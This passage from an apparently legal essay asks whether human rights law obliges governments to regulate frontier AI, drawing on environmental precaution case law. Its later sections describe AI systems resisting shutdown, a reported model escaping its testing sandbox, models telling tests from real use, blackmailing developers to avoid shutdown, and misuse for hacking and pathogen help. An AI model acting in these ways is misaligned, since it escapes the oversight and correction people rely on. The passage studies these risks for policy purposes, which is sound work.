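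The government did not seriously dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life. It argued that nobody had proved the pollution caused any particular applicant's disease, and it asked the Court to consider the case only under the right to private life. This defence was reasonable, because cancer has many causes and the Court in *Brincat* had looked closely at whether each man's illness was life-threatening and linked to asbestos.

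### How the Italian applicants met the threshold

Applying the test, the European Court of Human Rights found that unregulated dumping and burning of hazardous waste was inherently dangerous. The authorities had known about the burials since the early 1990s at the latest, and about the rising cancer rates since 1996. Early studies had not shown a definite link between the two, but they raised "credible prima facie concerns" about serious and potentially fatal effects. The judges also mentioned that the US Navy had taken precautions on incomplete information while the Italian state was still doing very little.

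On this basis the Court accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life. The risk was also imminent, because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in places that the state had listed as affected. The pollution there had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable" for decades. Since the applicants had shown they were exposed to such a risk, they did not have to prove that a particular pollutant had caused a particular illness.

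The Court relied largely on the state's list of municipalities instead of medical proof. It rejected complaints from people who had lived outside the listed area, and others because they were filed too late, including those of several people whose relatives had died. Only seven applicants succeeded, although the Court's reasoning about risk would apply to almost any resident of the ninety municipalities.

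The Court added, in line with a precautionary approach, that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular person's health could not cancel the state's duty. It reasoned that investigating the risk was one of Italy's most important duties, so if uncertainty were a defence, a government could escape its duty by failing to investigate.

### What Italy should have done

The Court expected Italy to assess the pollution, act against it and inform residents. Assessment came first, because officials had to know which areas were contaminated, and how badly, before they could judge the danger to health or decide how to manage it.

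Italy was late in taking even that first step. The European Court of Human Rights found no systematic attempt to map the pollution before 2013. The programme that began then covered only farmland and its irrigation water. In 2021, officials had still not begun to classify or test some of the land in the risk categories. A 2014 law gave the government ninety days to issue a regulation on contaminated farmland, but the government took about five years. By March 2019, the region had finished cleaning up only 3 per cent of the sites on its decontamination list, though the list also included sites polluted in other ways.

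Prosecutors had obtained some serious convictions, but too few to show that the state was protecting residents. The Court also criticised the sixteen-year secrecy over the 1997 testimony. Publishing individual health studies was not enough to inform people about a problem of this size, which called for a proper communication strategy. The government had to account for what it had done on each point, and gaps in its evidence counted against it.

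Because the failures were systemic, the Court used its pilot-judgment procedure, which is for structural problems that produce many similar complaints. According to Heri, it had never used the procedure in an environmental case before. Thirty-six similar applications against Italy were pending, with about 4,700 applicants. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to put in place the comprehensive strategy, the monitoring mechanism and the public information platform. The strategy had to combine local, regional and central government measures, with clear deadlines, identified resources and regular reports on decontamination. The monitoring body had to include members with no institutional ties to the state and publish its findings.

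The Court postponed its decision on compensation for the applicants' suffering, and said the decision might depend on how the Committee of Ministers judged Italy's progress. It also suspended the similar cases it had not yet sent to the Italian government. These orders are unusually detailed for a court that normally leaves the remedy to the state, but they are mostly about organisation. They do not specify which fields Italy must clean first or what technology it must use.

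### Lower threshold or longer exposure?

*Cannavacciuolo* made it easier for residents to rely on the right to life. They can now do so by showing exposure to a dangerous situation, without tracing an illness to its source. Heri notes that earlier right-to-life cases about environmental harm, including *L.C.B.*, had repeatedly failed on causation. She explains that the Court had already accepted general scientific studies as proof in pollution cases under the right to private life, and that it has now applied the same approach to Article 2. She therefore regards the judgment as an important extension of existing doctrine but not a revolution.

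It is much less clear that the Court relaxed the requirement that the danger be near. When it defined "real and imminent", it cited paragraphs 511 and 512 of the Swiss climate judgment, which set out the ordinary meaning, but not paragraph 513, where the Grand Chamber adjusted that meaning for climate change. It did not need the adjustment, because the pollution had surrounded the applicants for decades. As Heri points out, the judgment dealt with the situation after the event, following decades of inaction. The waste was already in the soil, water and air, and the uncertainty was about who had fallen ill because of it.

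Judge Eicke's vote in the Italian case supports the narrower reading. He had thought the effects of climate change too remote for Article 2, yet he joined the unanimous finding of a violation and wrote no separate opinion. He is unlikely to have done that if he believed the Chamber was abandoning the requirement of imminence. The July 2026 judgment in *Zayets v. Ukraine*, about the boy killed at an unofficial railway crossing, is also consistent with this reading, since residents had faced that danger for years.

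The best counterargument is the Court's point that a state cannot use its own failure to investigate to deny that it has a duty. If that is right, the duty to assess a danger must arise before anyone has established how serious the danger is. Someone bringing a complaint about AI could argue that a government which had never examined the most capable models was in the same position as Italy before 2013. But the Court limited its reasoning to "the specific circumstances of the present case", and started from the fact that the general risk had been known for a long time. Italy had not measured the effects of a proven hazard, whereas a government facing warnings about advanced AI could reply that the hazard's existence is itself in dispute.

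*Cannavacciuolo* would be more useful if AI systems were already killing people in scattered, hard-to-trace incidents, for example through faulty medical advice or attacks on hospital computers. Complainants could then rely on the pattern of harm without proving what happened in each case. For a single catastrophe that has not begun, they would still have to show that it was near.

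## Whether scientific uncertainty excuses inaction

A government accused of failing to regulate advanced AI would probably reply that experts disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. The usual legal answer is the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under Principle 15, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

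This wording removes only one reason for delay. A government can still argue that a measure costs too much for what it achieves, or that the state lacks the means to carry it out, because Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures and applies to states "according to their capabilities".

### Three claims about uncertainty

People rely on the principle for three different claims, each stronger than the one before:

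- Uncertainty does not forbid regulation. A government may act before anyone has proved the danger.
- Uncertainty does not excuse delay. A government that puts off a measure needs a better reason than lack of proof.
- Uncertainty requires regulation. A government must act against a serious possible danger even though nobody has proved it.

Whether a ruling permits precaution or requires it matters because what must be proved depends on who is suing. A government defending a ban against a chemical company only has to show that it was allowed to act. Residents who complain that there is no ban have to show that the government was obliged to act, or at least that its reason for waiting was a bad one. People who complain that a state failed to protect their lives are in the residents' position, so rulings that only permit precaution do little to help them.

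### Rulings that let governments act early

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) collects the main rulings on precaution in arguing that states must regulate AI. Many of these rulings come from disputes over products. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), the European Union's Court of Justice held that authorities may take protective measures without waiting until the risks "become fully apparent". In *Gowan* (2010), it allowed such measures only where studies leave the risk uncertain, real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises, and the restrictions are objective and non-discriminatory.

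EU judges have sometimes used stronger language. In *Artegodan*, a case about medicines, the EU's General Court described the precautionary principle as "requiring" authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice held that the EU had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about the possible risks of a relatively new product. Druzin and colleagues cite both cases as evidence of an obligation, but in each, companies were challenging action that authorities had already taken. The judges had to decide whether that action was lawful, not whether inaction would have been unlawful.

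The EU courts also had a treaty basis for the precautionary principle. The EU's founding treaty names the principle in its environmental provisions, and the General Court extended it to health and consumer safety. Neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the Covenant mentions it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has been more cautious about the precautionary principle. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated meat, its Appellate Body accepted that governments may act in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources", and it took a similar view in a 2001 dispute over asbestos. That would help a government whose AI rules were challenged as a barrier to trade. But in the hormones case the Appellate Body also held that the principle did not override the normal rules for interpreting a trade agreement. It added that, at least outside environmental law, the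 principle still lacked an "authoritative formulation".

In 2006 a WTO panel considered Europe's handling of genetically modified products, in a case known as *Biotech*. It declined to treat precaution as settled general law. The panel observed that the debate over whether it was a principle of general or customary international law was "still ongoing", and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. (Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, even without a treaty.)

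### Precaution as part of due diligence

Other international courts have since treated precaution as part of due diligence, which already binds states, without deciding whether it is a rule in its own right. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did so in a 2011 opinion on states that sponsor companies working on the deep seabed. It held that where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a state that disregards those risks fails in its due diligence.

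The International Court of Justice agreed in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It listed precaution among the principles that guide how states should interpret and apply binding rules. It described the duty to cooperate on the environment as customary law, but not precaution. The *Biotech* panel's remark is therefore still roughly accurate, but precaution now has a definite legal use that it lacked in 2006.

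The judges said that states "are required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, but that they "should" not refrain from acting or delay action where the science is uncertain. A government could argue that the second statement is only advice, as it could about the Human Rights Committee's request for "due regard" to precaution on the environment. But the International Court also endorsed the 2011 conclusion that a state breaches its obligations if it disregards plausible indications of risk. The second statement is consistent with that conclusion if a state must take an uncertain danger seriously but keeps considerable freedom over what to do about it.

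Two other passages would help someone complaining about an unlikely disaster. The Court held that the degree of risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm combined, and that states must take more care as either increases. This supports the argument, which the European Court has not adopted, that the number of lives at stake can make up for a low probability. The Court also held that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to assess the harm's probability and severity. A wealthy state that never looked for this information would have no excuse, though a state without the resources to obtain or use it may have one.

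The opinion is not binding, however, and it deals with harm to the environment. The Court also had the reports of the UN's climate panel, which it called comprehensive and authoritative. It did not have to apply its reasoning to a danger whose existence experts dispute.

### Precaution and the right to life in the Americas

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, linked precaution to the right to life in a 2017 opinion on the environment. According to ESCR-Net's summary, *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*, states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life and personal integrity when serious and irreversible environmental damage is possible, even without scientific certainty.

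The judges based this on due diligence and on the *pro persona* principle, under which courts prefer the reading of a treaty that best protects people. They pointed out that international instruments and national laws in the region already contained the precautionary principle. They did not have to hold that it bound every state as customary law. Another human rights court could reason the same way from its own treaty.

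In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) published a further opinion, on the climate emergency, at the request of Chile and Colombia. It recognised a duty to prevent real and immediate risks, much like the European Court's, and held that precaution supplements this duty. States must also act when they know, or should know, that public or private conduct "may create a risk of severe and irreversible damage", even if they lack absolute certainty.

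A possible risk is a much lower threshold than a real and immediate one. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also requires the resulting measures to be "effective", so a government could not comply merely by noting the warnings. This is the clearest support for the claim that uncertainty requires action to protect life. It is limited as a precedent for AI because the judges were again considering the environment, and they found the harm from climate change "to a great extent, predictable". They required states to take special care, which they called enhanced due diligence, partly because so much was known about the danger.

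### Cyanide in Romania and oil in the Barents Sea

The European Court of Human Rights has applied the precautionary principle mostly under the right to private and family life. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a plant at Baia Mare that extracted gold with sodium cyanide. In January 2000 a dam there gave way and released contaminated water. A father and son who lived nearby said the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. They could not prove that link, but they won because the authorities had not seriously assessed the plant's risks or properly informed the public. The Court supported this conclusion by citing the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle.

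The environmental guide published by the European Court of Human Rights' registry lists five cases in which the Court has mentioned the precautionary principle. *Tătar* is the most recent and the only full judgment among them, and none of the five concerns the right to life. The list omits *Cannavacciuolo*, the 2025 judgment on toxic waste in Campania, in which the Court took a precautionary approach to that right. Even counting that judgment, precaution has played only a small part in the Court's work.

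Its fullest recent statement came in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, on 28 October 2025. In 2016 Norway had granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that Norway had not assessed the climate effects before granting them, including the effects of fuel burned in other countries. Norway's Supreme Court had ruled that this assessment could wait until a company applied to start extraction.

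The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must conduct an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment, in good faith and based on the best available science, before authorising an activity that might expose people to serious harm from climate change. Its reasons included the grave and irreversible nature of the risks, "the principle of precaution" and the recent opinions of other international courts. For oil projects, the state must estimate the emissions from burning the fuel at home and abroad, and consult the public while all options are still open.

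By then the companies had given up all ten licences. The Court did not think this mattered, because the right to information about a planned activity exists to prevent harm and does not depend on whether the risk later materialises. This reasoning helps anyone who complains before a disaster.

The Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for Norway. It agreed that the process before the 2016 decision had not been fully comprehensive, and that the ministry had apparently approved several extraction projects without assessing the emissions from burning their oil and gas. But an exploration licence gave a company no right to extract, so the state could still carry out the assessment and refuse permission. The judges relied on a Supreme Court ruling that the authorities must not approve extraction if the climate and environment weigh against it, on a recent ruling by another European court about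 missing assessments, and on the government's assurance that it would assess future projects. Relying on the assurance was generous, because a campaign group, the Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign, had told the Court that the ministry continued to approve projects without these assessments after the government gave it.

The applicants had also relied on the right to life, but the Court examined the case under the right to private and family life (Heri and Jamali 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*). It said that it applies largely the same principles to both rights in environmental cases. A complainant could therefore argue that the right to life also includes the duty to assess, although the Court has not held this.

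| Authority | Strongest claim it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Uncertainty does not excuse delay | Covers cost-effective measures to protect the environment |
| EU courts | Uncertainty does not forbid regulation, with some statements that it requires action | The authorities had already acted in the cases where judges spoke of a duty |
| WTO rulings | Uncertainty does not forbid regulation | Precaution does not displace the text of trade agreements |
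| International Court of Justice, 2025 | Uncertainty does not excuse delay, and a state must not disregard plausible risks | Advisory, and about the environment |
| Inter-American Court, 2017 and 2025 | Uncertainty requires effective measures to protect life | Advisory, and about environmental damage |
| European Court, *Tătar* and *Greenpeace Nordic* | A state must assess the risks of a potentially dangerous activity | Decided under the right to private and family life |

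### Whether precaution applies outside environmental law

Almost all these authorities concern the environment or public health, and legal scholars disagree about whether the principle applies more widely. Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, its reach is "restricted to the environment". Within that field, he argued, states must take effective and proportionate action where there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible harm. Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and their co-authors wrote in 2018 that the principle has widespread support across many subjects and plays a role outside environmental law, though they acknowledged that states have no clear and uniform understanding of what it means.

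States have extended precaution beyond nature conservation in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows provisional measures when the science is insufficient. But states agreed on each of these texts for a particular subject, which they would hardly have needed to do if a general rule already covered every dangerous technology. Trouwborst's narrower reading therefore seems the safer description of general international law. No comparable treaty text applies the precautionary principle to the risk of losing control of an AI system.

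A court applying the right to life could leave this dispute unresolved. It would be interpreting a duty to protect people, which already covers explosives, reservoirs and railway crossings as well as pollution. It would have to decide what a careful government does when it is unsure whether people are in danger, and it could borrow the answer from environmental law without deciding that the whole principle applies.

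### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues against the strong version, under which uncertainty requires regulation. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this version by providing that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

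Sunstein argues that a rule like this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a new vaccine might have a rare and fatal side effect. Precaution seems to require the health ministry to withhold it. But withholding it might let an epidemic spread, so precaution also seems to require approval. A limited release carries some of both risks. The principle appears to give an answer only if officials overlook all but one of the dangers.

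This is a serious problem for the claim that uncertainty always requires regulation. It is a much smaller problem for the weaker claims that a government may act without proof and may not use lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, because a government that accepts both can still compare the dangers of regulating with those of not regulating. In human rights law, the rule against disproportionate burdens also leaves room for that comparison.

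Sunstein himself makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign a probability. In these cases, he accepts that precaution has "a legitimate place" and that a large margin of safety makes sense. Under what he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators should still choose the least costly way of achieving their aim, but they need less evidence that the harm is probable. Druzin and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation who rely on Sunstein tend to overlook this part of his argument.

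Someone has to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough for Sunstein's exception to apply, because otherwise anyone could demand regulation by imagining a terrible enough outcome. The original problem also returns if regulation might itself lead to a catastrophe, for example by leaving people without a defence against some other danger. The exception works best when only one of the options could end in disaster and the precautions against it are fairly cheap.

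### A duty to find out

A court could avoid most of these difficulties by adopting a weaker rule, under which the state must investigate when qualified people give plausible reasons to think an activity might kill on a large scale. This requirement would be part of the duty to prevent deaths. The separate investigative duty arises only after the event.

The authorities largely agree that states must investigate possible dangers. The International Court of Justice requires states to seek out scientific information, and the Inter-American Court lists a thorough risk assessment first among the requirements of enhanced due diligence. In *Tătar* and *Greenpeace Nordic*, the European Court treated assessment as a duty under the right to private life. It reasoned similarly under the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo*, where it refused to let Italy rely on uncertainty that Italy had done little to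 reduce. It would also be hard to call this duty a disproportionate burden, since studying a danger usually costs far less than banning the activity that causes it.

A government warned about a new technology would probably have to obtain companies' test results, have independent specialists examine them, and repeat this assessment as the technology changes. The duty would not dictate the government's conclusion. If the government found the danger remote after this assessment, it could defend its decision with reasons.

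The government's best precedent against even this modest duty is *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom*, the nuclear-test case, where the Court expected Britain to act only on a risk that already appeared likely. A complainant could answer with *Cannavacciuolo*, but the hazard there was not in dispute. The complainant might therefore be safer claiming the duty under the right to private life, where the European Court has developed it further.

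*Greenpeace Nordic* also assumes that the activity needs official permission. Norway could postpone its assessment because nobody could extract oil without a further decision by the state. If a company can go ahead without permission, the government has no later decision to wait for, so it would have to study the danger on its own initiative or create a licensing system.

A government that keeps commissioning studies instead of acting may still breach the duty. The International Court of Justice does not accept limited means as a justification for "undue delay", and Italy's slowness counted against it in *Cannavacciuolo*. If a government's own experts report a serious danger to life, it can also no longer plead ignorance. Istanbul's councils could not do so after the 1991 report on the methane in their rubbish tip.

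## Whether developing advanced AI is a danger governments must regulate

It is much easier to show that a state must study a possible danger than that it must regulate it. For frontier AI, the argument that governments must regulate runs as follows:

1. The right to life requires states to regulate activities that by their nature can put lives at risk.
2. Developing frontier AI is such an activity.
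3. The danger is real and foreseeable, and governments know or ought to know about it.
4. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of frontier AI.

*Öneryıldız* and General Comment 36 settle that states must regulate dangerous activities. International courts also support the claim about uncertainty fairly well, though mostly in environmental cases. The argument therefore depends on whether developing frontier AI is a dangerous activity and whether the danger is real enough. Before the European Court, a living complainant would also have to show that the danger is near.

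### The argument from extinction

Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, published the fullest version of this argument in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*. They write only about human extinction, a narrower category than catastrophic AI risk, and begin by discussing the technology.

They divide the danger into two problems. The control problem is how people could keep control of a system more intelligent than themselves, which might resist being shut down because it could not achieve any goal once it was off. The alignment problem is how to make a system do what its designers intend. The worst outcome would be to solve neither, and they think humanity might get only one chance, since people might never regain control. They think the probability of extinction is unknown but above zero, and they do not claim that it is likely. They cite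 a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Druzin and colleagues sort dangers by the state of the science. Scientists may agree that a danger exists, accept that it is possible but not know how likely it is, or disagree about whether it exists. Druzin and colleagues put extinction from AI in the last group and argue that the precautionary principle covers it. They compare it to climate change in 1991, when scientists were less sure of its cause than they are now. Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

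They turn to the right to life only after that. The duty not to kill applies only to AI that a state itself builds or uses, so they rely on the positive obligation to protect life, which also covers private companies. They reason that since mudslides can trigger this obligation, a rogue AI system could too. They accept that the European Court has asked for a "real and immediate" risk, but think this test would make human rights law of little use against grave dangers that remain uncertain. They argue that the law has moved beyond it, citing General Comment 36, the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion and the European Court's judgments on dangerous activities. They also quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the general comment and told his colleagues that states must deal with the causes of a violation, because waiting would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

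The resulting duty would require states to keep assessing the risks, pass laws on licensing and supervision, and investigate and prosecute those responsible after any attack that humanity survived. Being unable to predict a system's effects would increase the responsibility of a developer who went ahead anyway. Druzin and colleagues would also make developers show that they fully understand a product's dangers before selling it, because developers hold most of the information. But they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others.

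The argument is weakest where it moves from known dangers to disputed ones. Druzin and colleagues describe the Istanbul rubbish tip and the Vladivostok reservoir as activities whose threat to life "had yet to materialize". In both cases the disaster had already happened when the Court ruled, and officials had received specific warnings. Druzin and colleagues cite *Billy v. Australia* to show that a threat need not be imminent, but the islanders who brought that case lost their right-to-life claim. These cases show that a state must act before a disaster, but not that it must act while experts still dispute whether the hazard exists.

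Focusing on extinction also makes the case harder to argue than it needs to be. The right to life protects people from much smaller disasters, and a probability "above zero" would not satisfy even the British judges who required only that a risk be more than remote or fanciful.

### Earlier and official accounts

In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Voeneky, a law professor at the University of Freiburg, asked whether binding human rights could serve as a basis for governing dangers that might kill most or all people. She concentrated on risks from scientific and technical progress because humans are fully responsible if those risks materialise. She observed that years of debate and policy initiatives on such risks had left out the human rights framework.

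Her emphasis on human responsibility fits the European Court's case law, which gives states less room to plead limited resources when a danger is man-made. But she was asking about the foundations of an international system, while a complainant has to show that a particular state has already broken an existing duty.

Official guidance on AI is more cautious. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, part of an online handbook on AI and human rights, confirms that positive obligations can apply when the threat comes from a private company. It says these obligations "may require" states to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and to mitigate the risks they find. The passage focuses particularly on the deployment of AI systems, where governments often buy from or work with private companies, and it does not mention catastrophes.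 A European government could therefore hardly argue that private AI lies outside its positive obligations, but it could still deny that the handbook requires it to regulate frontier models.

The Council of Europe handbook also cites *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court held that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technologies bears special responsibility for balancing their benefits against people's rights. A complainant could quote this against a government that promotes itself as a leader in AI. But the analogy is loose, because the case concerned the state's own storage of fingerprints and DNA, not its failure to control a private company.

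### Whether the activity is dangerous by its nature

The European Court has never limited the duty to particular technologies, and it added climate change to its list of dangers based largely on a UN expert panel's findings.

AI now has its own expert report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The climate panel was confident about who was most at risk from heat, but the AI report records that experts disagree about the most extreme AI danger, loss of control, with some finding human extinction plausible and others implausible. A court could therefore accept both reports in full and still treat the two dangers differently.

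A government would probably argue that developing AI is not dangerous "by its nature". Methane and cyanide kill people directly, whereas a trained AI model is a file of numbers. It can harm someone only if a person misuses it or connects it to something else, and most people use AI for harmless purposes. The Vladivostok reservoir case weakens this argument, because the reservoir was also useful and usually harmless, yet the Court called running it a dangerous activity.

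A complainant could also avoid the objection by defining the activity more narrowly, as developing models with particular dangerous abilities. Companies already treat such models differently. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each applied extra safeguards to new models under their own safety policies, because the models might help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these safeguards but could not rule it out. These decisions suggest that even the developers think such models need special rules.

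An incident in July 2026 showed that an AI model can cause harm outside the laboratory while its developer is still testing it. This makes it hard to defend the position that governments might have to regulate the sale of models but not their development. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including this one. The lawsuit contains allegations rather than findings, and breaking into a technology company's systems is far less serious than causing a death.

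The claim that frontier AI is a dangerous activity is therefore fairly strong for models with identified dangerous abilities, but much weaker for AI development in general.

### What governments have heard

A complainant must also show that the government knew or ought to have known of the danger. There is plenty of evidence that governments have received warnings.

The most prominent human rights official to warn of the danger from advanced AI is Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid a shutdown. He asked the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, and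 called for independent verification.

Türk presented these measures as necessary, not as duties that states already have, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. The risks his office named included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Some of those would threaten lives only indirectly. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had already called on governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but no agreement existed when Türk spoke, The Next Web reported.

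British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw called global frameworks for managing the risks "still immature". *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names the country's representative on the report's advisory panel. A state that helped choose the report's advisers would find it hard to argue that it did not know of the dangers the report describes.

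Britain would find this especially hard. Druzin and colleagues note that in 2023 its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The United States has acted on concerns about advanced AI. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its abilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns about their hacking abilities. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, but a complainant in Europe could still cite these facts, much as the European Court cited the US Navy's precautions in the Campania waste case.

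Company leaders have given warnings too, and some have acted on them. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model to January 2027. It also asked Congress to consider waiting 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. A government has less reason to dismiss an AI company's warnings as advertising, or as an attempt to burden smaller rivals with regulation, when the company is delaying its own product.

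Hearing a general warning is still different from knowing of a particular danger, as the British nuclear-test case showed. Speeches about existential risk rarely describe how people would die. Test results on a particular model would be much better evidence of such knowledge.

### The case for waiting

Experts could say what would explode at the Istanbul tip, at what concentration and how to prevent it. No AI catastrophe has happened, and specialists disagree on how one would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as unusually ambiguous. Some sceptics it cites believe that AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

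Some critics conclude that governments should not plan for such events. An older essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates of the threat should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence, since nobody would be alive to record an extinction. The argument from survival also does not apply to disasters that kill many people but leave survivors, which have happened many times.

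An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, answers the broader claim that policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because they are uncertain by pointing out that regulators have long had to deal with uncertain risks in other fields. Some sceptics would also concede part of the complainant's case. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI a hypothetical threat, but accepts that "massive death from misuse" of less advanced AI is a real possibility. A complaint about misuse would therefore face less expert opposition than one about extinction.

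The American legal scholar John McGinnis makes the fullest case against regulating now in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argues that existential risks from AI are neither imminent nor probable, so regulators could not tell which research creates them and would hold back useful work. He adds that national rules might leave democracies exposed to rogue states, and that international rules would fail because no country could verify what another's laboratories were doing. He would instead subsidise AI that does not pose an existential threat, which would also build knowledge of the dangers. Regulators could reconsider regulation when they knew more.

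The benefits that McGinnis wants to protect could include saved lives. AI can speed up drug discovery and improve diagnosis, so a long halt might lead to the deaths of patients, who also have a right to life. A government could fairly argue that its duty to protect life counts against a long halt as well as for one.

This is a strong argument against a ban or a long pause, but a much weaker one against inspections, safety tests or a duty to report accidents, which would delay new medicines very little. The rule against disproportionate burdens already takes such delays into account. The benefits of AI therefore mainly affect how strict the rules should be, and do not show that the activity is safe.

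His claim that regulators cannot identify dangerous research has held up only partly. Since 2022 developers have built tests for particular abilities, such as helping with weapons, but those tests are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. That supports his doubts about regulators' knowledge, but it is a poor reason to delay regulation, because the danger might not be visible in advance.

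The subsidies he prefers may not be enough to meet a government's legal duty to protect life. The Court expects governments to license and supervise dangerous activities, and a subsidy gives nobody the power to stop an unsafe project. A government that paid for serious safety research could still argue that the Court lets governments choose how to protect life.

### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

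The European Court requires a complainant to show a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life that is close in place and time. How hard this is to show depends on which AI danger the complainant cites.

If a company were about to release a model that gives substantial help in making a dangerous virus, the danger would have the clearest mechanism of any AI danger, because everyone agrees that pathogens kill. It could also count as immediate. If "immediate" means present and continuing, as the British judges read it, the risk would exist from the day the model became available, even if nobody could say when an attack would come.

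The hardest question is whether the danger is "ascertainable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In another study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone with harmless tasks resembling steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Researchers cannot easily measure how much those obstacles matter, because a realistic experiment might break weapons treaties or national security laws.

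A government could not rely on that uncertainty for long. Much of the relevant information is classified, so the state may be better placed than anyone else to assess the danger. After the Campania judgment, it could hardly cite a lack of evidence if it had never looked for any. A complainant would have an easier task before the Human Rights Committee, since several developers have said they could not rule out their models giving this kind of help.

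### Attacks on hospitals and power grids

Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI for hacking. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government would struggle to call such attacks remote or speculative, particularly after the US government restricted models because of their hacking abilities.

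A risk to life would be hard to show. Most attackers want money or information, and data theft does not kill anyone. A complainant would need evidence that attacks shut down things that keep people alive, such as intensive-care equipment or the electricity supply in winter. A hospital patient on a ventilator would have a much stronger case than an ordinary electricity customer.

The complainant would also have to connect the danger to AI, since people hacked hospitals long before AI could help them. By the end of 2025, AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and researchers could not say how much it had increased the number of attacks. *Öneryıldız* helps the complainant a little, because the Court required only that the state's failures had contributed to the accident. A government could answer that the same models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so restricting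 them might leave hospitals less safe. It would need evidence about actual hospitals, because this argument could excuse almost any inaction.

### Losing control of a future system

In this example, developers build a system that evades every attempt to shut it down and kills people on a very large scale. If this happened, nobody would doubt that the threat was serious, but beforehand the hardest thing to show would be that it was imminent.

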